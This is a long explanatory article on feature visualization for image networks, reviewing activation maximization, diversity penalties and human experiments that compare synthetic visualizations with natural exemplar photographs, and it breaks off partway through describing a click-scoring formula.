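# Feature visualization methods designed to look more natural, and how they fare in human tests against natural images

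## Feature visualization and the finding that natural images explain units better

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and has a computer generate an image that makes that part respond strongly, hoping the image will show people what the part detects. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and it has since become a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to explain a network's internal processing.

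A much simpler way to find images that a given part of a network responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate that part most strongly. For years nobody measured whether people learn more from these photographs or from synthetic images. When a group led from the University of Tübingen did so in 2020, people learned much more from the photographs. Any later attempt to make synthetic images clearer or more natural has to be judged against that result.

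### Units and activation maximization

An image network passes a picture through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the type that most of the early studies used, each layer holds many small pattern detectors, and the network applies each detector at every position in the picture. One detector's responses over all positions form a grid of numbers called a channel or a feature map. A single entry in that grid is a neuron. The final layer produces one score per category, such as "candle" or "white shark". These scores are called logits before the network converts them into probabilities.

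A researcher may want to explain any of these units, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of the channels in a layer. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) covers all of them with the general form f(x) = a(x) · v, where a(x) is the list of activations that an image x produces in the chosen layer and v is a list of weights. For a single neuron, v has a one in that neuron's place and zeros everywhere else. For a whole channel, researchers usually average over all positions.

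Activation maximization is the search for an image x̂ that makes this response as large as possible:

x̂ = arg max f(x)

The search uses the same calculus that trains networks, but it keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. The computer starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change for each pixel that would raise f. It changes all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats this, often thousands of times. Even for a single category, the choice of target affects the result. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking images from logits than from probabilities. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a category's probability is often to reduce the evidence for other categories.

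Without added constraints, the procedure fills the image with fine-grained noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, which activate the unit very strongly. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. They say that nobody fully understands where the patterns come from, but that one likely contributor is the way many networks shrink the image from layer to layer, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones. Each such operation creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the optimizer then adds to the image.

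### How the 2017 images came about

Before 2017, some researchers penalized differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image at every step. Both methods suppress high-frequency noise, but they also suppress edges, which are high-frequency too and often what a unit detects. The image style that became standard comes from two other techniques.

One of them is Fourier parameterization. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad, slow ones that carry large areas of light and dark to very fine ones that carry detail. The optimizer adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the image as

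x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where z holds the adjustable numbers, w is a fixed set of scaling factors that are larger for low frequencies, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels. A step of a given size in z therefore changes the broad shapes in the image a great deal and the fine grain very little. Olah and colleagues chose the scaling so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and they also removed the correlations between colours that they measured in the training photographs.

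Unlike a penalty, this leaves the function being maximized unchanged, so the best possible image is also the same. It changes the path of the search, and therefore which of the many local maxima the search reaches. High frequencies can still build up if the gradient consistently increases them, so edges survive. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists easier optimization first among four reasons why a change of variables alone can change the result so much. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint.

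The second technique is to transform the image at random before each step. Noise patterns tend to depend on exact alignment with the network's grid, so a shift of a few pixels ruins them, while a curve or an eye survives the shift. The recipe of 2017 padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% either way, rotated it by up to five degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Written out, the computer now maximizes an average over random transformations τ:

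average over τ of f(τ(F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)))

Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 such steps per image. The resulting images have clean contours and strong colours, and many contain recognizable fragments of animals or objects, but they don't look like photographs.

They also ranked the available methods by how strongly each one constrains the image. Unconstrained optimization, which produces adversarial noise, is at one end. Next come frequency penalties and random transformations, then learned priors, which are models of what real images look like. Unaltered dataset images are at the other end. On this view, a natural exemplar is the most constrained kind of visualization, because the search can return only existing images.

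### The Tübingen experiments

By 2020 much research relied on images of this style, and doubts about them had accumulated. The techniques that remove noise are partly a matter of taste, and publications tended to show units that the researchers had picked by hand. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) addressed the dispute by measuring how well people could predict a unit's response after seeing the images. It appeared as a preprint in October 2020 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in May 2021.

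In each trial, a participant saw reference images on the two sides of a screen. In the standard display, one side had nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other had nine that activate it least. Two query images appeared in the centre, both ordinary photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's range. The participant had to choose the one that also activates the unit strongly, which guessing would get right 50% of the time, and rate their confidence from one to three. There was no time limit, and participants learned the right answer after every trial.

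Only the reference images differed between conditions. The synthetic ones were feature visualizations made with the code and settings of Olah and colleagues, plus a term that keeps the nine images different from one another. The natural ones came from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The first experiment also had a control condition with no reference images. The network was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Olah and colleagues had developed their method on this network, so the choice of network favoured synthetic images.

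The first experiment had ten expert participants and covered 45 units across nine layers of the network. The second had ten experts and thirteen lay people, and covered 80 units. It varied whether participants saw one or nine strongly activating images, and whether they also saw weakly activating ones.

| Display | Synthetic references | Natural references |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nine strong and nine weak images | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
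| Experiment 2: nine strong and nine weak images | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Experiment 2: one strong image only | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The margins are two standard errors of the mean. (For the single synthetic image, the abstract gives 65% and the results section 64%.) Participants in the first experiment scored close to chance without reference images, so the synthetic images did help. They helped less than photographs in all four displays of the second experiment. Going from one image to the full display raised accuracy by about 18 points with photographs and about 7 with synthetic images, which widened the gap. The natural score was nearly the same in both experiments, but the synthetic score for the same display was ten points lower in the second. The experiments used different units and participants, and the study does not isolate the cause of the drop, but the drop is a reason not to treat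 82% as a stable property of the method.

On correct answers, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images, and they reported being very confident much more often. Expertise made no significant difference, as people who worked with such networks scored about as well as people who had never heard of them. Both groups did better with natural images.

The team also checked whether hand-picked units make the method look better than it is. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment had been chosen because their visualizations looked easy to interpret, most of them from an overview published by Olah and colleagues. Accuracy on these units was slightly higher. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but a small effect appeared when both kinds were pooled (p = 0.035). Natural images still led to higher accuracy than visualizations on the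 hand-picked units. This limited evidence, from nine units and ten people, suggests that selection matters less than critics had feared.

Participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as explanations of a set of photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100. The average rating was near neutral, but ratings varied widely between individuals. A few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to look at.

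Natural images were not more helpful for every unit. For one unit in a fairly deep layer, four of the ten experts answered correctly with synthetic references and nine with natural ones. For another, in the last of the layers tested, nine answered correctly with synthetic references and four with natural ones. Borowski and colleagues suspected that in both cases the less helpful reference images were too diverse for people to find what they had in common. With ten answers per unit, these results are only suggestive, but they leave open the possibility that the two kinds of image complement each other.

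The synthetic images produced activations roughly ten times as large as those of the best photographs, yet people learned less from them, so higher activation is no guide to how much a person will understand. Matching the activation of the photographs did not make the synthetic images look like real ones either. When the team stopped the optimization early, at that activation level, the images had weak colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful feature.

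### How far the result reaches

One objection is that the test favoured photographs, because the query images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people who want to explain a network mostly want to know how it behaves on natural inputs, so these are the right inputs to test. They add that advocates of synthetic images had claimed that such images show more precisely what a unit detects because they are free from the limits of real photographs. The reply seems sound, but the experiments don't show how well either kind of image prepares people for unusual inputs.

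Raw scores on the two-choice test overstate how well people understand a unit, because people can also answer by ruling out the query image that resembles the weakly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another. Some participants in 2020 had also described ruling out images this way. The ranking of photographs above synthetic images is better supported, since two of the four displays in the second experiment contained no weakly activating references and the photographs led in those as well.

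The experiments also had two other limits that were clear from the start. The query images came from the extremes of each unit's range, which makes the choice as easy as possible, and only one visualization method was tested on one network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) addressed the single-network limit in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. They found natural exemplars more helpful than synthetic images in every network where they compared the two. One network had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which should give cleaner visualizations. This training substantially raised accuracy with synthetic images, but accuracy with natural images was still much higher.

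Natural exemplars, which the Tübingen group had included as a modest point of comparison, thus became the baseline that synthetic images had to improve on. They need no optimization or tuning for each new network, and nothing in them can be an artifact of a regularizer. If a synthetic image takes more work to make and people learn less from it, there must be some other reason to use it.

### What synthetic images were still expected to add

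The main justification for optimization is that it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes," as Olah and colleagues put it. If the photographs that most activate a unit all show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. The two nearly always occur together, so more photographs of dogs will not show which one matters. An optimized image should contain a whole face only if the face raises the activation. The two-choice task would not reveal this advantage even if it existed, because a participant who wrongly believes that the unit detects faces will still pick the photograph of a dog and be marked right.

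*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this expectation by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, and found no substantial advantage for synthetic images over natural ones. The causal argument for synthetic images is also in tension with making them look natural. Olah and colleagues noted that stronger constraints make images more realistic but increase the risk of misleading correlations. If a learned model of real images adds the dog's face because eyes usually come with faces, the picture looks better but no longer separates what activates the unit from what usually appears alongside it. A method that aims for naturalness has to improve legibility enough to outweigh this loss.

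Researchers can also use optimization for tasks that would be hard to do with a collection of photographs, such as finding how an image would have to change for a second unit to respond too, or following how a feature develops during training. The human studies did not test these uses, which remain a fair reason to keep the technique.

### Different methods, different complaints

The stated motives for work published after 2020 are mixed, and not all of it responds to the Tübingen result. Several of the ideas are older. Olah and colleagues had already used a term in the objective that makes the images in a set differ from one another, and had recommended checking synthetic images against dataset examples. In 2016, Anh Nguyen and colleagues had started optimizations from real photographs and searched for images inside a generative model. Of these older ideas, showing synthetic and natural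 images together is the most directly linked to the human studies, because Borowski and colleagues named it as a next step and much the same team then tested it.

Other methods aim to fix a practical failure on larger networks. The 2017 recipe worked for InceptionV1, but Fel and colleagues report that on modern architectures it gives uninterpretable images however many transformations one adds. They found that visualizations made for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, had far more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs do. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) criticize existing visualizations for repetitive patterns and irrelevant features, which get worse as networks grow. Both groups set out to make synthetic images legible again, but a method can fully achieve that and still teach people less than nine good photographs would.

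*Feature Accentuation* comes closer to a reply to critics. It takes up published objections to feature visualization, in particular that synthetic images may excite a unit through intermediate activations quite unlike those of natural images, and that one idealized picture does not explain why a unit responded to a particular photograph. But these objections are more about faithfulness and usefulness for particular images than about people's scores in human tests.

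The groups had different motives and collected the evidence each thought necessary, so their claims of "more interpretable" images are hard to compare. Some claims rest on tests with people, and others on appearance and automatic scores. The tests also differ in whether they included a condition in which participants saw natural exemplars. A test that compares a new method only with older feature visualizations can show that it improves on them, but not how it compares with natural images. The older method trailed photographs by ten points in one experiment and nineteen in the other, so a new method could improve on it considerably and still do worse than photographs.

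## Generating several different images for each unit

Activation maximization ends at one peak of a unit's response. If the unit responds to several kinds of thing, the resulting image shows only one of them or mixes fragments of several. The "grocery store" output of a classifier, for example, has to respond to both shop fronts and rows of fruit on a shelf. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) call each of these types of image a facet of the unit. They suspected that earlier feature visualizations had unnatural colours and jumbled objects partly because the objective didn't specify a facet, so different areas of the image came to show different facets.

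Repeating the search from fresh noise is not enough to produce varied images. Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 that different random starts usually led to the same final image. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that natural exemplars have a big advantage here, because a large collection of photographs already contains varied examples, including ones that activate the unit only moderately. Researchers have tried to get similar variety from optimization by starting from different images or by optimizing several images together and penalizing similarity between them.

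### Starting from clusters of photographs

Nguyen and colleagues chose different starting points. They worked with a variant of AlexNet, an early convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet categories. For a category such as "bell pepper", the procedure is:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the category through the network and record the activations of each one in the next-to-last layer, a list of 4,096 numbers.
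2. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most.
3. Arrange the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest cluster centre.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
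6. Run activation maximization ten times, each time with one of these blurry averages as the seed image.

For a unit inside the network, they replaced the category's photographs with the 1,000 validation images, or patches of images, that activate the unit most.

The images for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on white, a group of red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. Those for "grocery store" include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shop seen from its car park. Some of the produce images activated other outputs more than "grocery store", and the network's top labels for two of them were "custard apple" and "fig".

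Nguyen and colleagues were not sure why averages make good seeds. An average might supply the general colour layout of a facet, or it might preserve faint traces of all 15 photographs, some of which the optimizer then recovers. They also started the search from blends of two photographs from different clusters, mixed in varying proportions. The search usually ended in one facet or the other, rarely in a hybrid.

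However, the seed does not always determine the facet. When the search started from a stuffed pepper or a cut-open one, the result looked like a whole pepper. The paper offers several explanations: the facets share many details, the network may never have associated stuffing with the category, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search ends up at them. For some units in deeper hidden layers, the seed had even less influence. For example, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog.

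These failures make a set of images hard to interpret. If the stuffing disappears because the network ignores it, the synthetic image reveals something that a photograph of a stuffed pepper would not. But the stuffing may also disappear because the search moved to a larger peak nearby, which leaves the set missing a facet. The number of images also doesn't show how many facets a unit has, since Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand and left open how to find the true number of facets.

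Step 4 already produces photographs sorted by type. Nguyen and colleagues argue that synthetic images are still needed because sorted photographs do not show what the network has learned about a category, which is again the causal argument for synthetic images. Their evidence that their images are better than earlier ones is a side-by-side comparison, and they call the judgement subjective. Olah and colleagues wrote a year later that the approach had had limited success, though VITAL later returned to using clusters of real images.

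### Optimizing a batch with a similarity penalty

Olah and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy that needs no photographs. The computer optimizes a batch of images at the same time and adds a diversity term to the objective. They note that this term can take various forms, whose benefits they did not yet understand well. The form they used is based on the Gram matrix, which they took from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image, the computer takes the activations in one layer and calculates, for every pair of channels i and j,

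G_ij = Σ over positions (x, y) of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

An entry is large when both channels respond strongly at the same positions. Because the sum covers all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur and which occur together, but not where they are. The computer then writes each matrix as a list of numbers, vec(G), and compares the lists for every pair of images a and b by their cosine similarity. This equals 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no overlap. The diversity term is the negative sum of these similarities:

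C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} [vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖]

With a weight λ on this term, the computer maximizes

Σ_a f(x_a) + λC

A larger λ means that the optimizer will give up more activation for the sake of variety.

An invented example shows how the penalty works. Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and only two positions, left and right. The unit to be explained is the fur channel, averaged over both positions. The first image in the batch produces a fur response of 3 on the left and zero for every other response. The table lists four possibilities for the second image.

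| Second image | Fur (left, right) | Eyes (left, right) | Similarity to first image | C | Average fur response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.5 |
| Fur moved to the right | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.5 |
| Eyes added | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 1.5 |
| Eyes added, fur reduced | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 0.41 | −0.81 | 1.0 |

C counts the pair twice, once in each direction. Moving the fur does not raise the total, because the Gram matrix does not depend on position. Adding eyes changes the entries of the matrix from 9, 0, 0, 0 to 9, 0, 0, 9, so the similarity falls to 81/(9 × 12.73), or 0.71. The fur response stays the same, so the total rises for any positive λ. In the last row, the eyes displace some of the fur. Compared with the identical copy, this lowers the activation by 0.5 and the penalty by 1.19λ, so the total is still higher if λ is above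 about 0.42. The penalty therefore adds eyes to the image even though the unit in this example has no connection with them.

A real second facet would lower the similarity in the same way, so the formula cannot distinguish a new kind of thing that the unit detects from an addition that does not affect the unit.

In one example from Olah and colleagues, the ordinary optimized image for a unit showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. In the diverse set, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The penalty helped here by removing eyes that were not essential, but Olah and colleagues warn that it can also introduce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes.

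They also mention another weakness. For a unit that responds to balls, a person would want to see footballs in one image and golf or tennis balls in another, but the penalty can make the images differ in some less natural way. For a third unit, the set contained cats, foxes and cars, and photographs showed a similar mixture. In each case, the researchers used the photographs to work out how to interpret the synthetic set.

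Researchers may also want to find differences that leave a unit's response unchanged. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for batches of images that strongly activate a unit but are as distinct from one another as possible, to learn which changes the unit ignores. In the early layers of VGG-19, another convolutional network, they found some units that respond almost equally wherever the light and dark bands of a pattern fall. Such differences are less helpful to someone who has to work out from nine pictures what the unit detects.

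### The synthetic images that lost were already diverse

Both remedies are older than the human studies that favoured natural exemplars, and those studies included diversity in their synthetic conditions. According to their methods appendix, Borowski and colleagues added the diversity term whenever a display contained more than one strongly or weakly activating synthetic image. All the nine-image displays therefore used it, including those in which synthetic images scored ten and nineteen points below photographs. For the 2021 occlusion task, Zimmermann and colleagues describe their synthetic references as nine diverse images and refer to the same procedure for making them. Those images also had no substantial advantage over natural exemplars.

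So the negative results cannot be due to participants seeing only one facet of each unit, though the diversity penalty may have been poorly tuned. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to work especially well in early layers, where units detect simple patterns, but the images did not. For one such unit, the photographs clearly contrasted horizontal with vertical stripes, while the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. The researchers suspected that the diversity penalty contributed to this, along with settings not adapted to individual layers. The effect on participants was small for this unit, with seven out of ten answering correctly with the synthetic images and eight with the photographs.

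In their 2023 study of scale, Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight separately for each unit, because settings chosen for GoogLeNet worked poorly on other networks and the best weight could differ even between two units in the same layer. They first generated images without the penalty and checked that these activated the unit more strongly than any photograph in the dataset. Then they increased the weight, starting at 1 and multiplying by ten, until the images activated the unit less than the best photograph did. Next, they halved the remaining range six times to get close to the largest weight whose images still matched that photograph's activation. They ran the optimization for at least 2,500 steps and stopped only once the gradients were no longer shrinking. Each batch took between two and ninety minutes on a graphics card.

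This rule favours variety as strongly as possible while keeping the images' activation at least as high as that of photographs. It is unclear whether this helps people who look at the images. In the 2020 experiments, synthetic images made with the penalty still activated their units about ten times as strongly as photographs did, which suggests that the 2023 rule would allow a much heavier penalty on the same network. In the invented example above, the rule could allow the last row, where eyes displace the fur, as long as enough fur was left.

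The study compared synthetic images with natural exemplars on seven of its nine networks. It left out the other two, both vision transformers, because the team knew of no method that made legible images for them without a step they found hard to justify. They tested 84 randomly chosen units per network and collected 30 usable answers for each unit and type of reference image. Participants scored around 80% with natural exemplars, and lower with synthetic images on all seven networks. Scores with synthetic images also tended to be lower for networks that classify photographs more accurately, a trend that did not appear with natural exemplars.

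Participants were more confident with natural exemplars than with synthetic images on every network. With natural exemplars, their confident answers were also more often correct than their less confident ones on almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two networks, so people had little sense of when they had understood a unit. The team then made the task harder on two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, by choosing query images from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply with natural exemplars and came close to chance with synthetic ones.

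The study did not test synthetic images made without the penalty, so it cannot show whether diversity raised or lowered the synthetic scores.

### One reference image against nine

In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people did better with nine reference images than with one, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The team generated the nine synthetic images with the diversity penalty and the single image without it, so the number of images and their diversity changed together. The full display also contained weakly activating images, which may have contributed to its seven-point gain over a single synthetic image.

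The result shows that a diverse set of nine images is more useful to people, on average, than a single image, but not how much the penalty contributed. If nine separate searches would all have ended in nearly the same picture, as Erhan's finding suggests, most of the benefit must come from variety. But random transformations could produce some variety without the penalty, and the penalty may have added distracting details that reduced the measured gain.

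Artifacts of the penalty cannot fully explain why photographs do better, because photographs still led by eight points in the single-image display, where no penalty was involved. The artifacts might account for part of the larger gap in the full display. It is just as possible that additional photographs are more useful because they differ in ways that occur in real scenes, which helps people discard wrong guesses.

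No published human test appears to vary diversity alone. Fel and colleagues showed participants four images per unit from each visualization method, but the methods differ in much more than diversity. A direct test would use the same units and query images throughout and compare nine synthetic images from separate random starts, nine made with the diversity penalty, and nine natural exemplars. The best units to include would be those whose most strongly activating photographs fall into clearly separate clusters, since a diverse set could add the most there.

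## Showing synthetic and natural images side by side

Researchers who use feature visualization usually compare the synthetic images with photographs that activate the same unit, as *Feature Visualization* does for the unit that turned out to respond to fur. The human tests of 2020 gave participants one kind of image or the other, so they did not measure how well people do with both.

The usual argument for showing both kinds of image is that photographs are easy to recognize but don't isolate what causes a unit's response, while synthetic images may isolate the cause but are often hard to recognize. For example, a unit's top photographs might all show dogs' faces, while its synthetic images show dark, glossy circles in strange colours. Someone who saw both sets could work out that the unit detects dogs' eyes, which might not be clear from either set alone.

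Units also seem to differ in which kind of image explains them better. Borowski and colleagues found that experts understood one unit far better from photographs and another far better from synthetic images. For these two units, either kind alone gives an average of 6.5 correct answers out of ten, but people who always relied on the better kind would average nine. This is an extreme case, and in practice people don't know which kind to rely on. A mixed display could also confuse them if the images suggest different answers.

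### The occlusion task

Zimmermann and colleagues included a display that mixed synthetic and natural images in their 2021 experiment on whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a unit to respond. They reasoned that people who know the cause should be able to predict how the unit responds when something covers that cause.

Each trial used one of the 20 photographs that most activate a unit. The computer placed a square of 90 by 90 pixels, 40% of the image's width, at every possible position p in the photograph x. It filled the square with the average colour of the pixels underneath and recorded the unit's activation f(x_p). The trial used the two positions at the extremes:

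p⁺ = arg max f(x_p)  and  p⁻ = arg min f(x_p)

At p⁻ the square hides the part of the photograph that matters most to the unit's activation, and at p⁺ it hides a part the activation does not depend on. Participants saw nine reference images on the left of the screen and the intact photograph on the right, with the two covered versions below it. They had to choose the covered version that activates the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The instructions avoided technical terms and described the task as choosing the image a machine would favour.

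Covering part of a photograph can produce an image unlike anything in the network's training data, so the unit's response might be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary photographs. To check this, the team compared the network's five most likely labels for each image before and after covering part of it with a square. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the images, so the squares had little effect on the network as a whole.

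The network was again InceptionV1, whose main layers each run several operations in parallel, called branches. From each of nine layers, the team randomly chose one unit from the branch that applies 3×3 filters and one from the branch that pools neighbouring positions, for a total of 18 units. All of them had appeared in the first experiment of 2020. The team prepared ten sets of images for each unit.

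Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, took part in each condition. Each person saw only one type of reference image and answered 18 main trials without feedback. Participants first had to answer all four practice trials in a block correctly, except in the condition without reference images, where practice trials had no obvious answer. Three very easy trials among the main ones helped the team identify inattentive participants. Two of the researchers also answered all the trials in every condition, to estimate how well anyone could do.

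### Five sets of reference images

| Condition | What participants saw as references | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reference images | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic | Nine feature visualizations | 67 ± 4% |
| Natural | Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Five photographs and four feature visualizations | 66–67% |
| Blurred | Nine photographs, each blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |

The margins are two standard errors, and for the last three conditions they lie between three and five points. (The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, while its results section and the project page by Zimmermann and colleagues give 67%.)

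The mixed set contained the five photographs that activated the unit most, excluding those used as query images, and four synthetic images that the team generated as a separate diverse set. The blurred set used the same photographs as the natural one. The team kept one square patch of each photograph sharp, in the position that gave the blurred image the highest activation, and blurred the rest enough to hide details but not the general scene. The patch was the same size as the squares in the query images. The sharp patch showed participants where to look, so this set should have been particularly helpful for a task about the most important part of an image.

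All four types of reference image raised accuracy by about the same amount, and only the no-reference control differed significantly from the other conditions. The two researchers scored one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, with a similar pattern across conditions. They saw the mixed display after seeing the same trials with synthetic images and with photographs, so they were unusually well placed to combine the two, but the mixed display gave them no clear advantage.

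The large advantage for photographs found in 2020 was also absent. To check whether the online setting was responsible, the team repeated the earlier test, in which people choose between two different photographs, with 130 crowdworkers per condition. The crowdworkers scored 84 ± 3% with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones, a wider gap than in the laboratory. Natural references remain much more helpful when people judge which photograph activates a unit more strongly, but this advantage seems to disappear when they judge which part of a photograph matters.

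This result weakens the main argument for a mixed display, which is that synthetic images add information about causes. On a task designed to measure that information, they did no better than photographs. The other argument, that different units need different kinds of image, also found little support. Accuracy varied greatly between units. It was clearly below chance for one early unit, while a deep unit that seems to detect a yellow and black pattern was among the easiest. But for most units, accuracy was similar in all five conditions, so choosing the better kind of image for each unit would help little.

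Zimmermann and colleagues also compared people's answers trial by trial using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. People in the natural and mixed conditions made more similar choices than people in the other conditions. Those who saw only synthetic images agreed relatively little. The researchers suggest that participants use photographs more consistently because they are used to seeing them. Participants in the mixed condition may have relied mostly on the five photographs rather than the synthetic images, though the experiment did not test this directly.

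### Why the experiment could have missed a benefit

The mixed set had nine images, like the others, so its four synthetic images replaced four photographs. If the synthetic images were as useful as the photographs they replaced, the score would not change. The experiment therefore shows that replacing almost half of the photographs did no measurable harm, but not whether adding synthetic images to all nine photographs would help.

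People could also guess many of the answers without knowing anything about the unit. Accuracy without reference images was ten points above chance, and reference images added only about seven more. To see how such guessing might work, the team tried four simple rules:

- **Centre:** choose the version whose square is further from the middle of the image, since photographers tend to put the main object there.
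- **Object:** choose the version in which the square hides less of the most prominent object.
- **Variance:** choose the version in which the hidden pixels vary less, because a square over plain sky probably matters little.
- **Saliency:** choose the version in which the square hides the area that people are less likely to look at, according to DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look.

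The object and variance rules did best, with about 63% each, slightly more than participants scored without reference images and only about four points less than they scored with them. A computer can apply three of the rules, but the object rule relied on labels from three of the researchers. In 58 of the 180 trials, they could not identify a main object, so the analysis used random choices. The object rule's 63% is the average of the three researchers' scores. Their majority vote scored 70%, higher than the crowdworkers' average in any condition, although a majority vote among crowdworkers might also have scored higher than their average. Participants' choices agreed most closely with the saliency rule, which suggests that many of them judged the query image by what stood out in it.

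The positions of the squares also made the task easier. The team picked the two extremes to make the difference as clear as possible. But if a unit detects a dog's eyes, one square will cover the eyes and the other will often land on the background. A person who wrongly thinks the unit detects the whole face would still choose the version with the background covered, and would be right. The task can distinguish this belief from the correct one only when both squares fall on or near the face. It is therefore a weak test of the precision that people expect from synthetic images, and a mixed display could improve people's understanding without improving their scores.

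Other trials were hard regardless of what people knew. The team measured the difference between the two versions relative to the activation of the intact photograph:

[f(x_p⁺) − f(x_p⁻)] / f(x)

The difference in activation between the versions of a photograph varied widely, even though all the photographs activated their units very strongly. Accuracy tended to rise with this difference, especially for units in the pooling branch. When a unit responds to a pattern that fills the whole image, no single square removes much of it, so even a complete description of the unit would help little in choosing between the versions. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of fixed size and shape limits how precisely the test can cover the part of an image that drives a unit.

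All of this left little room for differences between the types of reference image, and the measurements were too imprecise to detect small ones. If two conditions each have a margin of three points, the difference between them has a margin of about √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. With margins of three and five, it is 5.8. Since reference images of any kind added only about seven points, the mixed set would have needed to increase that benefit by more than half to be clearly better. The measurements could easily have missed a gain of two or three points, which might be worthwhile for someone who inspects thousands of units.

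The blurred set pointed directly to the most important patch, yet accuracy stayed at the same level. Perhaps the blur removed context that people needed to identify what was in the patch, cancelling the benefit of the hint. Or perhaps knowing where to look in the reference images does not help much, because the hard part is finding the same feature in a new photograph. If so, synthetic images would not help much either, however clearly they isolated the cause. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

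A fairer trial of mixed displays would use the older task from 2020, where people can guess little without references and their answers depend much more on what they learn from the images. But neither the test by Borowski and colleagues nor its crowdworker replication had a condition that combined natural and synthetic images. In the 2023 comparison of nine networks by Zimmermann and colleagues, each trial also used only one kind of reference.

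### What later studies show participants

The most extensive recent test with people, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and colleagues, May 2026), showed participants both kinds of image together. It compared six vision transformers. Two had learned to classify labelled photographs, and four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and serve as a basis for many tasks. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so participants instead had to explain directions in a layer's activations. To find these directions, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each vision transformer. This additional network rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time, and each entry in the list corresponds to one direction.

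The display for each unit has three panels. The left panel shows one synthetic image made with MACO, the magnitude-constrained method of Fel and colleagues. The middle panel shows nine photographs that strongly activate the unit. The right panel shows the same photographs as RISE heatmaps, which mark the areas where the unit responds. RISE covers random parts of an image many times and records how the response changes. The instructions call the panels hints and warn participants that the computer-generated image may look "a little bizarre or unnatural".

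After studying the display, participants either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the unit to respond, or described in a sentence what the unit detects and rated their confidence. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the attention checks.

Clicks are difficult to compare between units, because some units respond to a small spot and others to half the image. The researchers therefore ranked all the pixels in the new photograph's heatmap. If p is the share of pixels that rank at or below the clicked one, and m is the same share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

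s = 0.5 · p/m  if p is below m
s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m)  otherwise

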